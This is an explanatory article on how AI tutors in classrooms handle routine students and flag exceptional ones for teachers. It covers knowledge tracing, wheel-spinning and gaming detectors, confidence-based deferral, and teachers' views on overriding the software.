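# Teacher override of AI tutors: automating routine cases and flagging exceptional ones

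## What does it mean for an AI tutor to handle routine cases and flag exceptional ones?

An AI tutor is software that gives a student tasks, feedback and hints adapted to that student. Older AI tutors follow hand-written rules and keep a statistical model of what the student can do, while newer ones use a language model to write their replies. Schools have tried them since the 1980s, usually with a teacher in the room, so the teacher and the software have to divide the work of each lesson. In one widely studied arrangement, the software teaches most students most of the time, alerts the teacher to the few it serves badly, and lets the teacher overrule it.

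In a hypothetical algebra lesson, thirty students work at laptops with an AI tutor. The tutor checks each step, marks errors, gives a hint when a student requests one and picks the next problem. Twenty-seven students make progress this way, but one of the others repeats the same sign error, another clicks through the hints until the answer appears, and a third has stopped typing. The only teacher can be at just one desk at a time.

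The twenty-seven are routine cases, which the software handles automatically. The other three are exceptional cases, which the software is likely to handle badly or lacks the information to handle well. For each of these, the teacher sees a flag, a signal that a particular student or exchange needs attention. The teacher can also override the software by rejecting, changing or reversing what it has suggested or done. For instance, if the tutor has lined up harder equations for the student with the sign error, the teacher can move that student back to simpler ones. The software sorts students by estimates of skill and rules about behaviour, and it will get some of them wrong, for example if one of the twenty-seven is copying from a neighbour.

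The case for this division of work is that the software and the teacher have different information. The software records every step, error and hint request for thirty students at once, which no person could do. The teacher sees faces, remembers last week and has a plan for the class. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes a lesson in which a teacher wore smart glasses that displayed the tutor's alerts. One alert marked a seventh-grader as possibly off task. The teacher thought this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling, and learned that the student had gone through a break-up the weekend before. The teacher offered the student the day off from mathematics. The alert was accurate about the behaviour but gave no information about its cause. This is a single anecdote, which the designers themselves describe as memorable,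 so it is weak evidence of how often alerts and teachers complement each other this well.

### The classroom before flags

Tutoring software could already do much of what it does in such a lesson by the early 1990s. *Intelligent Tutoring Goes To School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes PAT, an algebra tutor for ninth-graders in Pittsburgh. PAT has if-then rules that can generate both the correct steps of a solution and the usual mistakes. It compares each student action with those rules, so it can mark a wrong entry at once and, if the error is common, display a message about it. The first hint points to the relevant information in the problem, and further requests bring up more detail. PAT also uses knowledge tracing, which estimates from a student's answers the probability that the student has mastered each skill. A student who can write equations with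 positive slopes but struggles with negative ones therefore gets more problems with negative slopes.

In the 1993–94 school year, 470 students used PAT together with a new algebra curriculum. They scored 15% higher than comparison classes on standardised tests and 100% higher on tests written around the new curriculum's aims. The software's contribution to these results is unclear because the curriculum changed at the same time and students spent only about 25 of 180 class periods with PAT.

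That year the developers also did not let the software decide when students moved on to the next lesson. Knowledge tracing chose the problems within a lesson, but every student moved on after three or four class periods, whatever the estimates of mastery were. One reason was that this decision, though routine for the software, was awkward for teachers, who were unsure how to fit thirty different speeds to the rest of their course. The developers also wanted more data on their skill model.

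*Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Schofield, Evans-Rhodes and Huber, 1989) is the best early source on what teachers did while the software ran. Between 1985 and 1987, the researchers spent about 100 hours watching two teachers use a geometry-proof tutor in a large urban high school, and about as long in classes without it. In ordinary lessons, the teachers mostly called on stronger students. One teacher let a student choose who would answer for extra credit; the student picked one of the two slowest girls in the class, and the teacher said afterwards that this kind of attention was embarrassing. With the tutor running, the same teacher spent much more time on slower students: "I'm giving more help to them than I ever was able to". The rest of the class had something useful to do, and few students noticed who the teacher was helping.

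But the teachers started fewer of these conversations than before because requests from students kept them busy. "He doesn't teach us any more," one student told the interviewer. "He just helps us." Help therefore went largely to students who asked for it. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, noted that some students stubbornly refuse help that they need, and their tutors at the time gave hints only on request. A student who asked neither the program nor the teacher for help could go unnoticed until the teacher happened to look at the right screen. Students liked that their mistakes on the computer were private, but this privacy also removes a cue that the teacher would have gotten from a wrong answer at the board. Decades later, Holstein and Aleven still describe the usual practice in these classrooms as teachers circulating and peeking over shoulders. A flag is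 meant to bring the teacher to students who haven't asked for help.

### Approving, correcting and taking over

People often use "human in the loop" for any system that involves a person, which obscures differences that matter in a classroom. With an approval gate, the teacher approves everything before it reaches a student. With correction, the tutor acts and the teacher can step in or reverse the result. With handover, the tutor handles most cases and passes selected ones to the teacher.

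When a teacher spends five minutes with one student in a class of thirty, an approval gate makes the other twenty-nine wait for their next message. Under correction, they keep working, but any mistake by the tutor stands until the teacher notices it. Under handover, they also keep working, and the tutor sends flags to the teacher's tablet. Handover takes the least teacher time per student, but it depends on the software flagging the right cases, because a teacher with a list of three names has less reason to look at the other twenty-seven students.

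In one German university course, reviewers could correct an AI learning assistant but had no way to reach a student while the mistake still mattered. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight advanced students who taught tutorials for a statistics lecture and also reviewed the assistant's chats with 159 students. Each reviewer commented on at least five conversations a week. Students had long since read the assistant's answers by the time a reviewer commented, so a comment could affect only later conversations, and the team updated the model with the comments just once in three months. The reviewers found the work repetitive and remained unsure whether their comments made any difference.

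### Necessary step or outside corrector

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw these lines more clearly by looking at what causes the output. A person is "in the loop" if the process can't produce an output without their contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

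Baum and Laux's best illustration comes from an older scale of automation levels. At level five, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves it. At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux see this as a change in kind, though the scale counts it as one more step in machine authority. A classroom example supports their view. If the teacher is looking elsewhere, a drafted message stays unsent at level five but goes to the student at level six.

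A teacher can correct an AI tutor by watching the class live and intervening, by reading the logs in the evening and changing the settings, or by setting limits beforehand, such as a rule that nobody may skip the unit on fractions. Only live intervention can change what a student receives today. Faas and colleagues classify their own reviewers' work as periodic review.

Handover fits the scheme less neatly. If the tutor stops for three flagged students until the teacher arrives but runs freely for everyone else, only some of its outputs need the teacher, so the system as a whole meets neither definition. Baum and Laux allow for this, since they say the label depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. If the labels are applied student by student, the teacher is a necessary step for anyone whose tutor has stopped and an outside corrector for anyone who keeps receiving problems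 while a flag shows. Whether a flag pauses the tutor is therefore a design decision, and two products with identical dashboards could differ on it.

The distinction also supports their claim that routine approval is not oversight. They define an overseer as someone who has prepared for the job, can consciously monitor the system, and can intervene where necessary to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" before anything happens is part of the process itself. If that person clicks without exercising judgement, the approval requirement is formally met but no errors are caught.

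What counts as oversight is partly a matter of definition, and a teacher who reads every draft will catch mistakes whatever the activity is called. An approve button doesn't show that anyone checked the work. A teacher can oversee an AI tutor without reviewing every case, so reviewing only the cases the software selects may count as oversight. It counts only if the teacher has the time, information and authority to act on the cases that matter, including those the software did not select.

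Often the same teacher will both approve some actions and supervise the rest. Baum and Laux accept that this may be unavoidable but warn of automation bias, the tendency to go along with what a machine proposes. They recommend that someone less involved in the individual decisions look for patterns across many of them, or that the interface show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. In a school, a head of department could review a month of one teacher's approvals.

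### Splitting tasks and sharing them

Researchers on classroom technology use the term "orchestration" for planning, monitoring and steering a whole class in real time. In *Pair-Up*, Yang, Echeverria and colleagues (2023) use Holstein and Olsen's distinction between two ways people and software can orchestrate a lesson together. In role splitting they take on different tasks, while in role sharing they play similar parts and contribute to the same task.

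In the algebra lesson, the software and the teacher split some tasks and share others. The software checks thousands of algebra steps, and the teacher finds out why a student has gone quiet. They share the decision about whom to visit next, because the software suggests a student and the teacher chooses. FACT, a system that Yang and colleagues discuss, supports that shared decision by alerting teachers to students who need help and recommending whom to help and with what. Yang and colleagues' own tool, Pair-Up, suggests which students should work together, and the teacher can follow the suggestion or pair students differently.

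Teachers have the most use for overrides when they share a role with the software, because both then make the same decision and may disagree. When roles are split, a teacher who is unhappy with the result has a larger complaint, that the software should not have been given the task.

### Where the idea came from

By 1995, Anderson and colleagues had seen their Pittsburgh tutors used in two ways. In programming courses at Carnegie Mellon, their own university, students learned mostly alone with the software and only occasionally took problems it could not handle to a teacher. The researchers did not think this would work in high schools, where they expected students to get stuck too often in ways the tutor could not fix. In the thirty classes then using the tutors at one Pittsburgh school, they saw effective teachers circulate and help students whom neither the program nor their classmates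 could help. They described the tutor as an assistant that deals with "the more routine learning problems" and leaves the harder ones to the teacher.

In the same paper, Anderson and colleagues wanted teachers to be able to switch off or overrule mastery learning, under which a student advances only when the software's estimates reach a set level. They also suggested a crude form of handover for classrooms, in which the last hint might stop short of giving the exact step, so that a student who was still lost would go to the teacher. This would depend on students asking for help, though, and some would not.

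Baker (2016), in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans*, noted that researchers had built tutors that could respond to boredom or hold a conversation, yet the most widely used tutors remained simple. One of them, ASSISTments, gave fixed hints, let students move on after three correct answers in a row, and showed teachers the next morning what the class had got wrong. Baker suggested that the field might do well to keep tutors simple and put the sophisticated analysis into reports for people who can act on them.

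The argument turns on how automated responses fail. An encouraging message may not encourage anyone the twelfth time, and a program whose intervention makes a student cry has little means of detecting it. An instructor can change course, and may know something about the student's situation that never entered the data. Baker also saw a use for the instructor's silence. If an instructor receives a warning about a student and chooses to do nothing, that may mark a special case which the model cannot recognise, and developers could retrain the model on such cases. (It may also mean that the instructor was busy.)

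Baker presented these ideas as hypotheses and conceded that sophisticated tutors might just be taking a long time to move from research into wide use. Simple systems are also cheaper to build, so their popularity is weak evidence that they teach better. Teachers also differ in how well they help students, even when they receive the same report.

At Carnegie Mellon, Holstein, Aleven and their co-workers turned the general idea into a design method that starts by asking what the teacher and the AI each do better. Holstein et al. assign the teacher emotional support and flexible explanation of concepts when more practice may not be enough. Holstein and Aleven add the condition that there should be a reason to expect complementary strengths. Pairing a person with a system often brings no improvement and sometimes does harm, and one cause is the lack of such a reason. Teachers who know their thirty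 students well are more likely than most people to complement a system, but each flag still has to meet the condition. An alert that a student is idle helps a teacher whose back is turned much more than one who is already looking at the student.

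## How does the system decide which students to flag?

An AI tutor has to infer from answers, hint requests and pauses whether a student has learned a skill, is guessing or has given up. This is harder for tutors built on language models, because students write in free text, which the tutor may misjudge.

### Estimating what a student has learned

Knowledge tracing usually takes a Bayesian form, which Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, still count among the most widely used student models. It treats each skill as either mastered or not mastered, and works with four probabilities:

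- L, the probability that the student has already mastered the skill
- S, the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a student who has mastered it
- G, the probability of a lucky guess, meaning a right answer from a student who has not
- T, the probability that a student who lacks the skill learns it at this step

Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, give the standard update, which ignores forgetting. Bayes' rule first revises L in light of the answer:

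After a right answer: M = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)

After a wrong answer: M = LS / (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G))

The model then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

New L = M + (1 − M)T

Suppose L is 0.30, S is 0.10, G is 0.20 and T is 0.10. After a right answer, M is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and the learning step raises it to about 0.69. After a wrong answer, M is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05, and the learning step raises it to about 0.15. A single answer moves the estimate a long way. Two more right answers would raise it from 0.69 to 0.92 and then 0.98, so a tutor with a mastery level of 0.95 would move this student on after three right answers in a row.

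The model is less informative about a student who keeps failing. With the same numbers, further wrong answers lower the estimate from 0.15 to 0.12 and then to about 0.11. It stays there because the formula adds a 10% chance of learning after every attempt, even a failed one. The estimate is therefore nearly the same after the fourth wrong answer as after the fourteenth, though a teacher would want to know the difference.

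Developers estimate the four numbers from earlier students' records. For factoring polynomials in ASSISTments, Badrinath and colleagues obtained a starting L of 0.17, a G of 0.26 and a T of 0.13, so the numbers above are ordinary. But Pradhan and colleagues point out that quite different values can fit the same records equally well, and that most software reports a single best estimate with no margin of error. A dashboard that displays "69% mastered" is therefore more precise than the evidence supports.

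Neural networks often predict the next answer better than this 1990s model. But according to a comparison Badrinath and colleagues cite, much of their advantage disappears when the 1990s model accounts for forgetting. General-purpose language models don't seem to have replaced either kind. At the 2026 Educational Data Mining conference, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues presented a poster whose title reports that specialised knowledge tracing models are faster, cheaper and more accurate than language models.

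### Wheel-spinning

Wheel-spinning means continuing to practise a skill without getting closer to mastering it. Beck and Gong introduced the term in 2013 and counted a student as wheel-spinning on a skill if they had not answered three questions in a row correctly within their first ten opportunities to practise it.

The cut-off is arbitrary, and other reasonable tests pick out different students. *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compares Beck and Gong's test with one based on knowledge tracing. The second test applies once the model's prediction for the next answer would be about the same whether the student got the current one right or wrong. If the predicted chance of success is still well below its maximum at that point, the student counts as wheel-spinning.

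Zhang and colleagues applied both tests to two sets of algebra records from MATHia, a widely used commercial mathematics tutor, and one set from a geometry tutor. They counted each student's work on each skill as one case. Beck and Gong's test labelled 6.6%, 0.56% and 10.2% of cases in the three sets as wheel-spinning, while the other test labelled 24.2%, 2.17% and 13.2%. Of the cases that at least one test labelled, both labelled 22%, 14% and 42%. A detector that is very accurate by one definition can therefore be inaccurate by the other.

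The same definition gives different rates depending on how researchers treat students who stop early. Zhang and colleagues discarded cases with fewer than ten attempts and no run of three right answers. Wan and Beck (2015), in *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*, counted these cases as wheel-spinning and got a rate of about 20% in ASSISTments.

By the tenth attempt, the student has already wasted the time, so a useful detector has to predict wheel-spinning earlier. Wan and Beck's detector is a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Its features include the number of right answers so far, the current run of right answers, response times, rapid guesses and how often the student has opened the last hint, which gives the answer. It scores a student who will wheel-spin higher than one who will not about 88%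 of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested how early such predictions become usable. After four steps, 77% of the flags from their best model, a random forest, were right on Beck and Gong's label (precision), and the model flagged 64% of wheel-spinning cases (recall). On the label based on knowledge tracing, the figures were 91% and 81%. In the first three steps, almost every model was below 20% on both measures for Beck and Gong's label, and recall stayed extremely low in the data set where wheel-spinning was rarest. From the fourth step on, a model that used only the percentage of right answers did nearly as well as the complex ones. A teacher who can see a student's running score therefore already has much of the detector's information, but cannot follow thirty students at once.

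None of this explains why a student is stuck. Wan and Beck suspected missing prerequisites, and found that students in the bottom fifth for prerequisite knowledge were wheel-spinning in 50% of cases, against 10% in the top fifth. But when they replaced the prerequisites with two skills chosen at random, the detector did about as well. The difference may therefore reflect how well a student does in general, so this evidence doesn't justify a flag that recommends a particular review unit.

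### Gaming, idleness and repeated errors

A student who is gaming the system also gets wrong answers, but in a recognisable order. Researchers had an expert think aloud while looking through students' actions, and turned the expert's reasoning into 13 patterns. In one, the student clicks through the hints looking for the one with the answer, enters a wrong answer, and then enters a similar wrong answer. The detector checks the student's record for each pattern and reports gaming wherever it finds a match.

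Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, trained a neural network to find such patterns by itself. Their data came from 59 students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had labelled short sequences of the students' actions, about 6% of them as gaming. The network was right on 91% of the sequences it had not seen in training, which is lower than the roughly 94% that a detector would get by never flagging anyone. The network's precision was 32% and its recall 42%. The expert's own patterns did slightly better overall, with a precision of 31% and a recall of 53%.

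Rules for idleness and errors are simpler. Jin, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Help?*, applied four of them to 1.6 million actions by 358 MATHia students:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Idle | No action in the software for two minutes or more |
| Misuse | Rapid guessing, abuse of hints or other gaming |
| Struggle | Three or more attempts to master a skill without success, despite the software's help |
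| Doing well | Errors in fewer than 20% of the last ten actions |

A repeated-error flag can use the same window as the previous rule, with a higher limit. Yang and colleagues gave teachers separate indicators for "lots of errors" and "many attempts" in Pair-Up, alongside the mastery estimates from knowledge tracing.

An idle flag almost always correctly shows that the student has not touched the software for two minutes, but the student may be working on paper or waiting for a friend to finish. The struggle rule has some independent support. Jin and colleagues found that struggling students had about 2.5 times the odds of requesting a hint in the same 15 minutes, while idleness and misuse did not predict hint requests. This fits the idea that the struggle label picks out students who want help, though the comparison would miss students who want help but never request it.

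### Why most flags can be wrong

Exceptional cases are rare almost by definition, which limits how far a teacher can trust any single flag. Suppose 3 of 30 students are stuck, and a detector catches 80% of stuck students but wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it flags 2.4 of the 3 stuck students and 2.7 of the other 27. The teacher sees about five flagged students, fewer than half of whom are stuck.

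If ten students in the same class were stuck, the detector would flag eight of them and two others, so 80% of its flags would be right. If only 0.56% of cases were real, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' data sets, about one flag in 23 would be right. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a school whose students get stuck more or less often than those in the vendor's test.

Most detectors produce a probability, and the designer chooses how high it must be to trigger a flag. A higher threshold gives the teacher fewer false alarms but misses more stuck students. The middle row below shows the detector just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for a stricter and a more lenient setting.

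| Setting | Stuck students flagged, of 3 | Others flagged, of 27 | Share of flags that are right | Teacher time at five minutes a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 3% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 69% | 13 minutes |
| Middle: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 2.4 | 2.7 | 47% | 26 minutes |
| Lenient: catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 2.9 | 8.1 | 26% | 55 minutes |

The lenient setting flags nearly every stuck student, but visiting everyone it flags would take the teacher longer than a 45-minute lesson. The strict setting leaves the teacher free for most of the lesson, but it misses more than one stuck student.

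One way to set the threshold is to choose the value with the highest Youden's index, as the developers of a grading system did in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026). The index is the share of real cases caught plus the share of other cases correctly left alone, minus one. The middle setting has the highest index, at 0.70 against 0.57 and 0.65. It would also score highest in a class with fifteen stuck students, or with a teacher who had only ten minutes to spare, because the index doesn't depend on the number of stuck students or the teacher's time.

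Another way to decide which students to flag is to weigh how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a stuck student is four times as bad as a wasted visit, the system should flag anyone whose probability of being stuck is above 20%. (At exactly 20%, the expected loss is the same whether the teacher stays away, 0.2 × 4, or visits, 0.8 × 1.) It is hard to agree on the ratio, and teachers could reasonably give different numbers on different days, which is a reason to let them move the threshold themselves.

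### When the tutor judges free text

A tutor built on a language model can still use rules about idle time, but its record of right and wrong answers is less reliable because the language model itself grades the answers. *DICE* (2026) reports one case from simulated tutoring in which the tutor asked three more guiding questions before confirming a correct answer, and another in which it replied "That's correct!" to a wrong one.

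The second failure can also hide the student from the teacher. If the software passes the tutor's verdict on to knowledge tracing, the estimate in the earlier example rises to 0.69 when it should drop to 0.15. After a few such verdicts, a student with a firm misconception looks ready to move on, and the system doesn't flag them.

*DICE* attributes both failures to the training data. The people or models that labelled the examples could see the correct solution when deciding how a teacher should respond, but a tutor in use has only the student's response. If this is right, a tutor could do well on its training examples and still be poor at deciding when to step in.

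Students can also get stuck in conversation without giving a wrong answer that the software can count. Many developers instruct the model to guide students with questions and hints and never give away the answer. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) contrasts this with human tutors, who make their help more specific after a failure and less specific after a success. An AI tutor that responds to every failure with another general question could keep a student wheel-spinning until the student gives up. The system could reasonably flag a student who fails several times in a row while the hints get no more specific.

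Developers can also check the tutor's messages separately from the student's progress. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a second language model reviews feedback before students receive it. The paper recommends that people set the quality thresholds, audit the results periodically and set clear rules for passing failed feedback to a person. It recommends this because the reviewing model evaluates the text of the feedback and does not directly measure what the student understands. The model can therefore approve an accurate, well-written message when the student is still confused.

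### The threshold rule for deferral

Deferral applies a threshold to the system's confidence in its own output. The system computes a confidence score c for each case and compares it with a threshold t. If c is at least t, the system acts alone; if c is lower, it passes the case to the teacher. Two quantities describe the result:

Coverage = P(c ≥ t), the share of cases that the system handles alone

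Selective risk = P(system is wrong | c ≥ t), its error rate on those cases

Suppose a tutor judges 100 answers and 70 of them reach the threshold. If the tutor is wrong about 7 of those 70, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 10%. A higher threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the risk.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases the tutor still handles if and only if no band of confidence scores is more accurate than the cases above it. For example, suppose a tutor is right 90% of the time when its confidence is between 0.7 and 0.8, but only 80% of the time above that. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 then sends the more accurate cases to the teacher, and the tutor's accuracy on the cases it keeps falls to 80%.

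Most recent tests of deferral in education involve grading short answers, where human grades are available for comparison. These tests are relevant to tutoring because a tutor also has to decide repeatedly whether a student's answer is right.

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Language models are often poorly calibrated. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, found that models trained to grade gave confidence scores near 0.99 even when their grades were wrong. With such scores, a system that flags only cases below 0.9 sends the teacher almost no cases, however many mistakes the model makes.

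Raikote and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen to bring its confidence as close as possible to its accuracy on answers that people had already graded. They then used graded answers to find a confidence threshold that met a target for reliability. On three data sets, the system graded 35% to 65% of answers alone at what they call expert level, a score of at least 0.80 on a standard measure of agreement with human graders. Agreement was far lower on the answers it deferred, which means it was deferring the ones it was more likely to misgrade.

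Temperature scaling corrects confidence scores that are too high or too low overall. For yes-or-no verdicts, it cannot change how the scores rank, and deferring the right verdicts to the teacher depends on that ranking. A grader that is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

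Ranking answers by confidence was the main weakness in the tests reported in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026). Seven open-weight models judged whether students' science answers met a requirement, and the paper compared three sources of confidence: a number the model reported, the agreement among five repeated verdicts, and the probability the model assigned to its "yes" or "no". The self-reported number was the best calibrated. Repeating the question helped little because all five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases.

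When reporting their own confidence, the larger models judged 74% to 78% of answers correctly. To keep the error rate on automated cases within 10%, they could handle only 4% of the long chemistry answers, 17% of the answers about circuits and 31% of those on general science. Given one right verdict and one wrong one, the models had higher confidence in the right one only 61% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because 86% of the self-reported and probability scores were above 0.8, a threshold near the middle of the scale would defer almost no answers.

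These shares look much worse than Raikote and colleagues' 35% to 65%, but the two teams set different targets, and Raikote and colleagues had trained their model on graded answers. The models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested are also weaker than the best now available, particularly in calibration. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, report an average gap of 2.0 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for a model built to choose among fixed answers, compared with 10 points for the best grader in Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' tests. They measured this on a general benchmark in October 2026, so it is uncertain how well the result would carry over to fourteen-year-olds' incomplete answers about circuits.

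Even 65% coverage would be too low for a live lesson. A teacher who grades in the evening can handle the remaining 35% of answers, but if thirty students each send one answer a minute during class, the teacher would be called more than ten times a minute. A live tutor would have to combine evidence from several exchanges before calling the teacher. One design is to pass on whole problems instead of single answers. *Festival of Learning Insights* (2026), from Georgia Tech's DILab, describes a dashboard for the lab's teaching assistant Jill Watson that sends the teacher the needs the assistant could not resolve, along with what the student has tried.

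Thresholds also go out of date. Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data, such as when a student has answered only three questions, from uncertainty caused by a change in circumstances, such as a new textbook in January. A count of past observations is a good guide to confidence in the first case but can mislead in the second, because the system has plenty of observations from conditions that no longer hold. Doku tested this on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records, so it applies to schools only by analogy. On the film ratings, he also trained a classifier to detect "exceptional" cases directly, meaning those where the main model had made large errors. The classifier's score for distinguishing them from ordinary cases fell from 0.71 to about 0.62 on new data, where 0.5 is chance. A detector of students whom the tutor serves badly could become less accurate in the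 same way, and a school would need to recheck it after any change of course or software.

### Allowing for the teacher's mistakes

The threshold rule considers only how likely the system is to be wrong. It sends every doubtful case to the teacher, including those where the teacher would do no better. Learning to defer, a method that Doku traces to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, also models the person's errors. In its simplest form, the system passes on a case when

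P(system is wrong) > P(teacher is wrong) + cost of the teacher's time

Suppose a tutor has 85% confidence in its verdict on a student's explanation, and the teacher would be right 99% of the time. A confidence threshold of 0.80 leaves the case with the tutor, while learning to defer passes it to the teacher if gaining 14 points of accuracy is worth the teacher's time. Now suppose the question is whether a student is guessing. The tutor has 60% confidence, but the teacher, who cannot see how quickly the student answered, would be right only 55% of the time. The threshold rule would interrupt the teacher for a decision that is less likely to be right than the tutor's.

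The method requires more data than most schools have. To estimate a teacher's error rate, developers need the teacher's judgement on many cases, including cases the system would normally handle itself, and a reliable correct answer for each. A new teacher and a veteran would also need to review different cases, so a model of the average teacher may flag the wrong ones for a particular teacher.

### Need and benefit

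A teacher with time for three visits needs a ranking of students more than a threshold for flagging them. The benefit of a visit is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it, so ranking students by how likely they are to be stuck may not direct the teacher to those a visit would help most.

Suppose one student is almost certainly stuck on equations and has gaps that go back two years. A five-minute visit from the teacher would raise this student's chance of mastering the skill today from 5% to 10%. A second student is only half as likely to be stuck, and has a single confusion about signs. The same visit would raise this student's chance from 40% to 85%. The first student ranks higher by need, but the second ranks higher by benefit because the visit adds 45 percentage points instead of 5.

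Need is much easier to estimate than the benefit of a visit. Ordinary records contain each student's outcome either with a visit or without one, never both. Simply comparing visited students with the rest is misleading because teachers don't choose whom to visit at random. If they mostly visit students in serious trouble, those students may do worse than the rest even if every visit helped. A school could get a fairer estimate by randomly choosing which students of similar priority to visit, then comparing the later work of those who were visited and those who weren't.

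*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles Based on Student Needs* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to allocate human tutors according to how much students would benefit. Early evidence suggested that lower-performing students gained more from human help, so the team assigned one tutor to every four students for proactive support and one to every ten for reactive support. Compared with students who had only the software, those with human tutors spent 25% more time on task, gained 36% more in skill proficiency and grew 61% more on a standardised test. These gains could come from having human tutors at all, rather than from how they were allocated. Testing the allocation rule would require a comparison group with the same number of tutors spread evenly across students.

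In that programme, the students who most needed help were also the ones who benefited most from it. Where the two groups differ, ranking by benefit could in every lesson pass over the student with two years of gaps, because a single visit would achieve little. A teacher might still visit that student first, or use the flag to arrange longer help outside the lesson.

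## Which decisions do teachers want to keep, and which would they hand over?

Once the software has flagged a stuck student, the student could get an easier problem, a visit from the teacher or help from a classmate. Researchers have asked teachers how far they would let software make this choice by itself, mostly by showing them sketches of imaginary lessons. Much of this work concerns help from a classmate, because choosing a partner takes both data about skills and knowledge of how students get along.

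### Pairing students

Teachers sometimes pair students on the spot when several need help at once. The teacher has to notice who is stuck, find a suitable partner and decide when the two should go back to working alone, while teaching everyone else. In an early classroom trial of software for this, a person behind the scenes stood in for the software. The results suggested that people and software should share control, but showed little about who should do what.

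In *Surveying teachers' preferences and boundaries regarding human-AI control in dynamic pairing*, Yang, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) showed 54 mathematics teachers storyboards in which teachers, students and an AI system arranged student pairs during a lesson with adaptive mathematics software. The teachers wanted to share control with the system to lighten their load. They wanted it to propose pairs, explain its proposals and point out risky pairings. But they hesitated to let it pair students automatically, even when they were busy, and they were less inclined to let it override a pairing they had proposed.

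A proposal can save a teacher a lot of work even if the teacher has to approve it. A class of thirty contains 435 possible pairs, far too many to compare during a lesson. If the software proposes one pair, the teacher only has to judge whether those two students can work together today. An explanation makes that judgement quicker. If the stated reason is "one student has mastered the skill that the other is missing", the teacher can tell that the software matched them by skill and didn't take into account a quarrel they had last week.

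Teachers' reluctance to be overruled has a drawback, because the software will sometimes be right. For example, a teacher might choose a friendly, confident helper who has not mastered the skill either. A warning would give the teacher this information and still let them decide, which may be why teachers welcomed warnings more than overrides. But a warning only works if the teacher reads it and takes it seriously.

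When Yang and colleagues later built Pair-Up, they followed these preferences. The tool highlights students it suggests as "Solvers", who would work on the equations, or "Tutors", who would help them. It can make these suggestions at random or match a student who is making slow progress on a skill with one who can probably help. The teacher starts and ends every collaboration.

### More than accuracy

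*How Teachers Conceptualise Shared Control With an AI Co-Orchestration Tool* (Lawrence, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses material from the whole design process behind Pair-Up. The material came from six design methods involving 76 middle-school mathematics teachers, each of whom took part in one to three. *Co-designing AI-based orchestration tools to support dynamic transitions* describes similar work with teachers over three sessions, in which designers revised a prototype, including how it divided control between teachers, students and the AI. The survey and the reanalysis both come from the design of one tool, so their participants probably overlap, and the reanalysis does not independently confirm the survey.

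Lawrence and colleagues grouped their main points about the teachers' views under five headings: control, trust, responsibility, efficiency and accuracy. Handing decisions over to the system can save teachers time, but how many they can sensibly hand over depends on how accurate it is. Teachers who trust the system more than its accuracy warrants approve bad pairings, while those who trust it too little waste time rechecking good ones.

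Responsibility also gives teachers a reason to want the final say over pairing, even when software makes better pairs on average, because parents will call the teacher if a pairing goes badly. If responsibility matters to teachers as much as accuracy, better software alone will not persuade them to automate pairing. A school would also have to settle who answers for the software's mistakes.

### Tasks, help and data

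Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, asked about a wider range of decisions. They interviewed 15 German schoolteachers, and separately 16 students, using speed dating, a method in which people react to several possible futures one after another. Each teacher saw eight storyboards, two each on learning content, help, data sharing and group work. The student had full control in one storyboard of each pair, and the AI did in the other. Every story had a good ending and a bad one.

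The teachers stressed that they must be able to override the tasks the AI assigned. A primary-school teacher explained that a task can look suitable but prove too hard and frustrate the child, so a teacher needs "the opportunity to change something". The same teacher said that teachers often misjudge tasks in this way too. This argument supports making bad choices easy to reverse, whoever made them, but gives no particular reason for teachers to approve each task beforehand.

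For group work, teachers doubted that an AI could detect who gets along with whom or how a student feels that day. They also expected some students to contribute nothing, and one teacher thought a quarter of the class would refuse to work or try to sabotage the activity. Teachers wanted to give the system more information, such as how well certain groups had worked together before.

Teachers were more willing to let the software find students who needed help. One first-year teacher valued an overview of which students were struggling, especially in larger classes. Another wanted to decide how to approach flagged students, because walking straight to one could look like an accusation. This teacher would still move around the room and check in with students from time to time.

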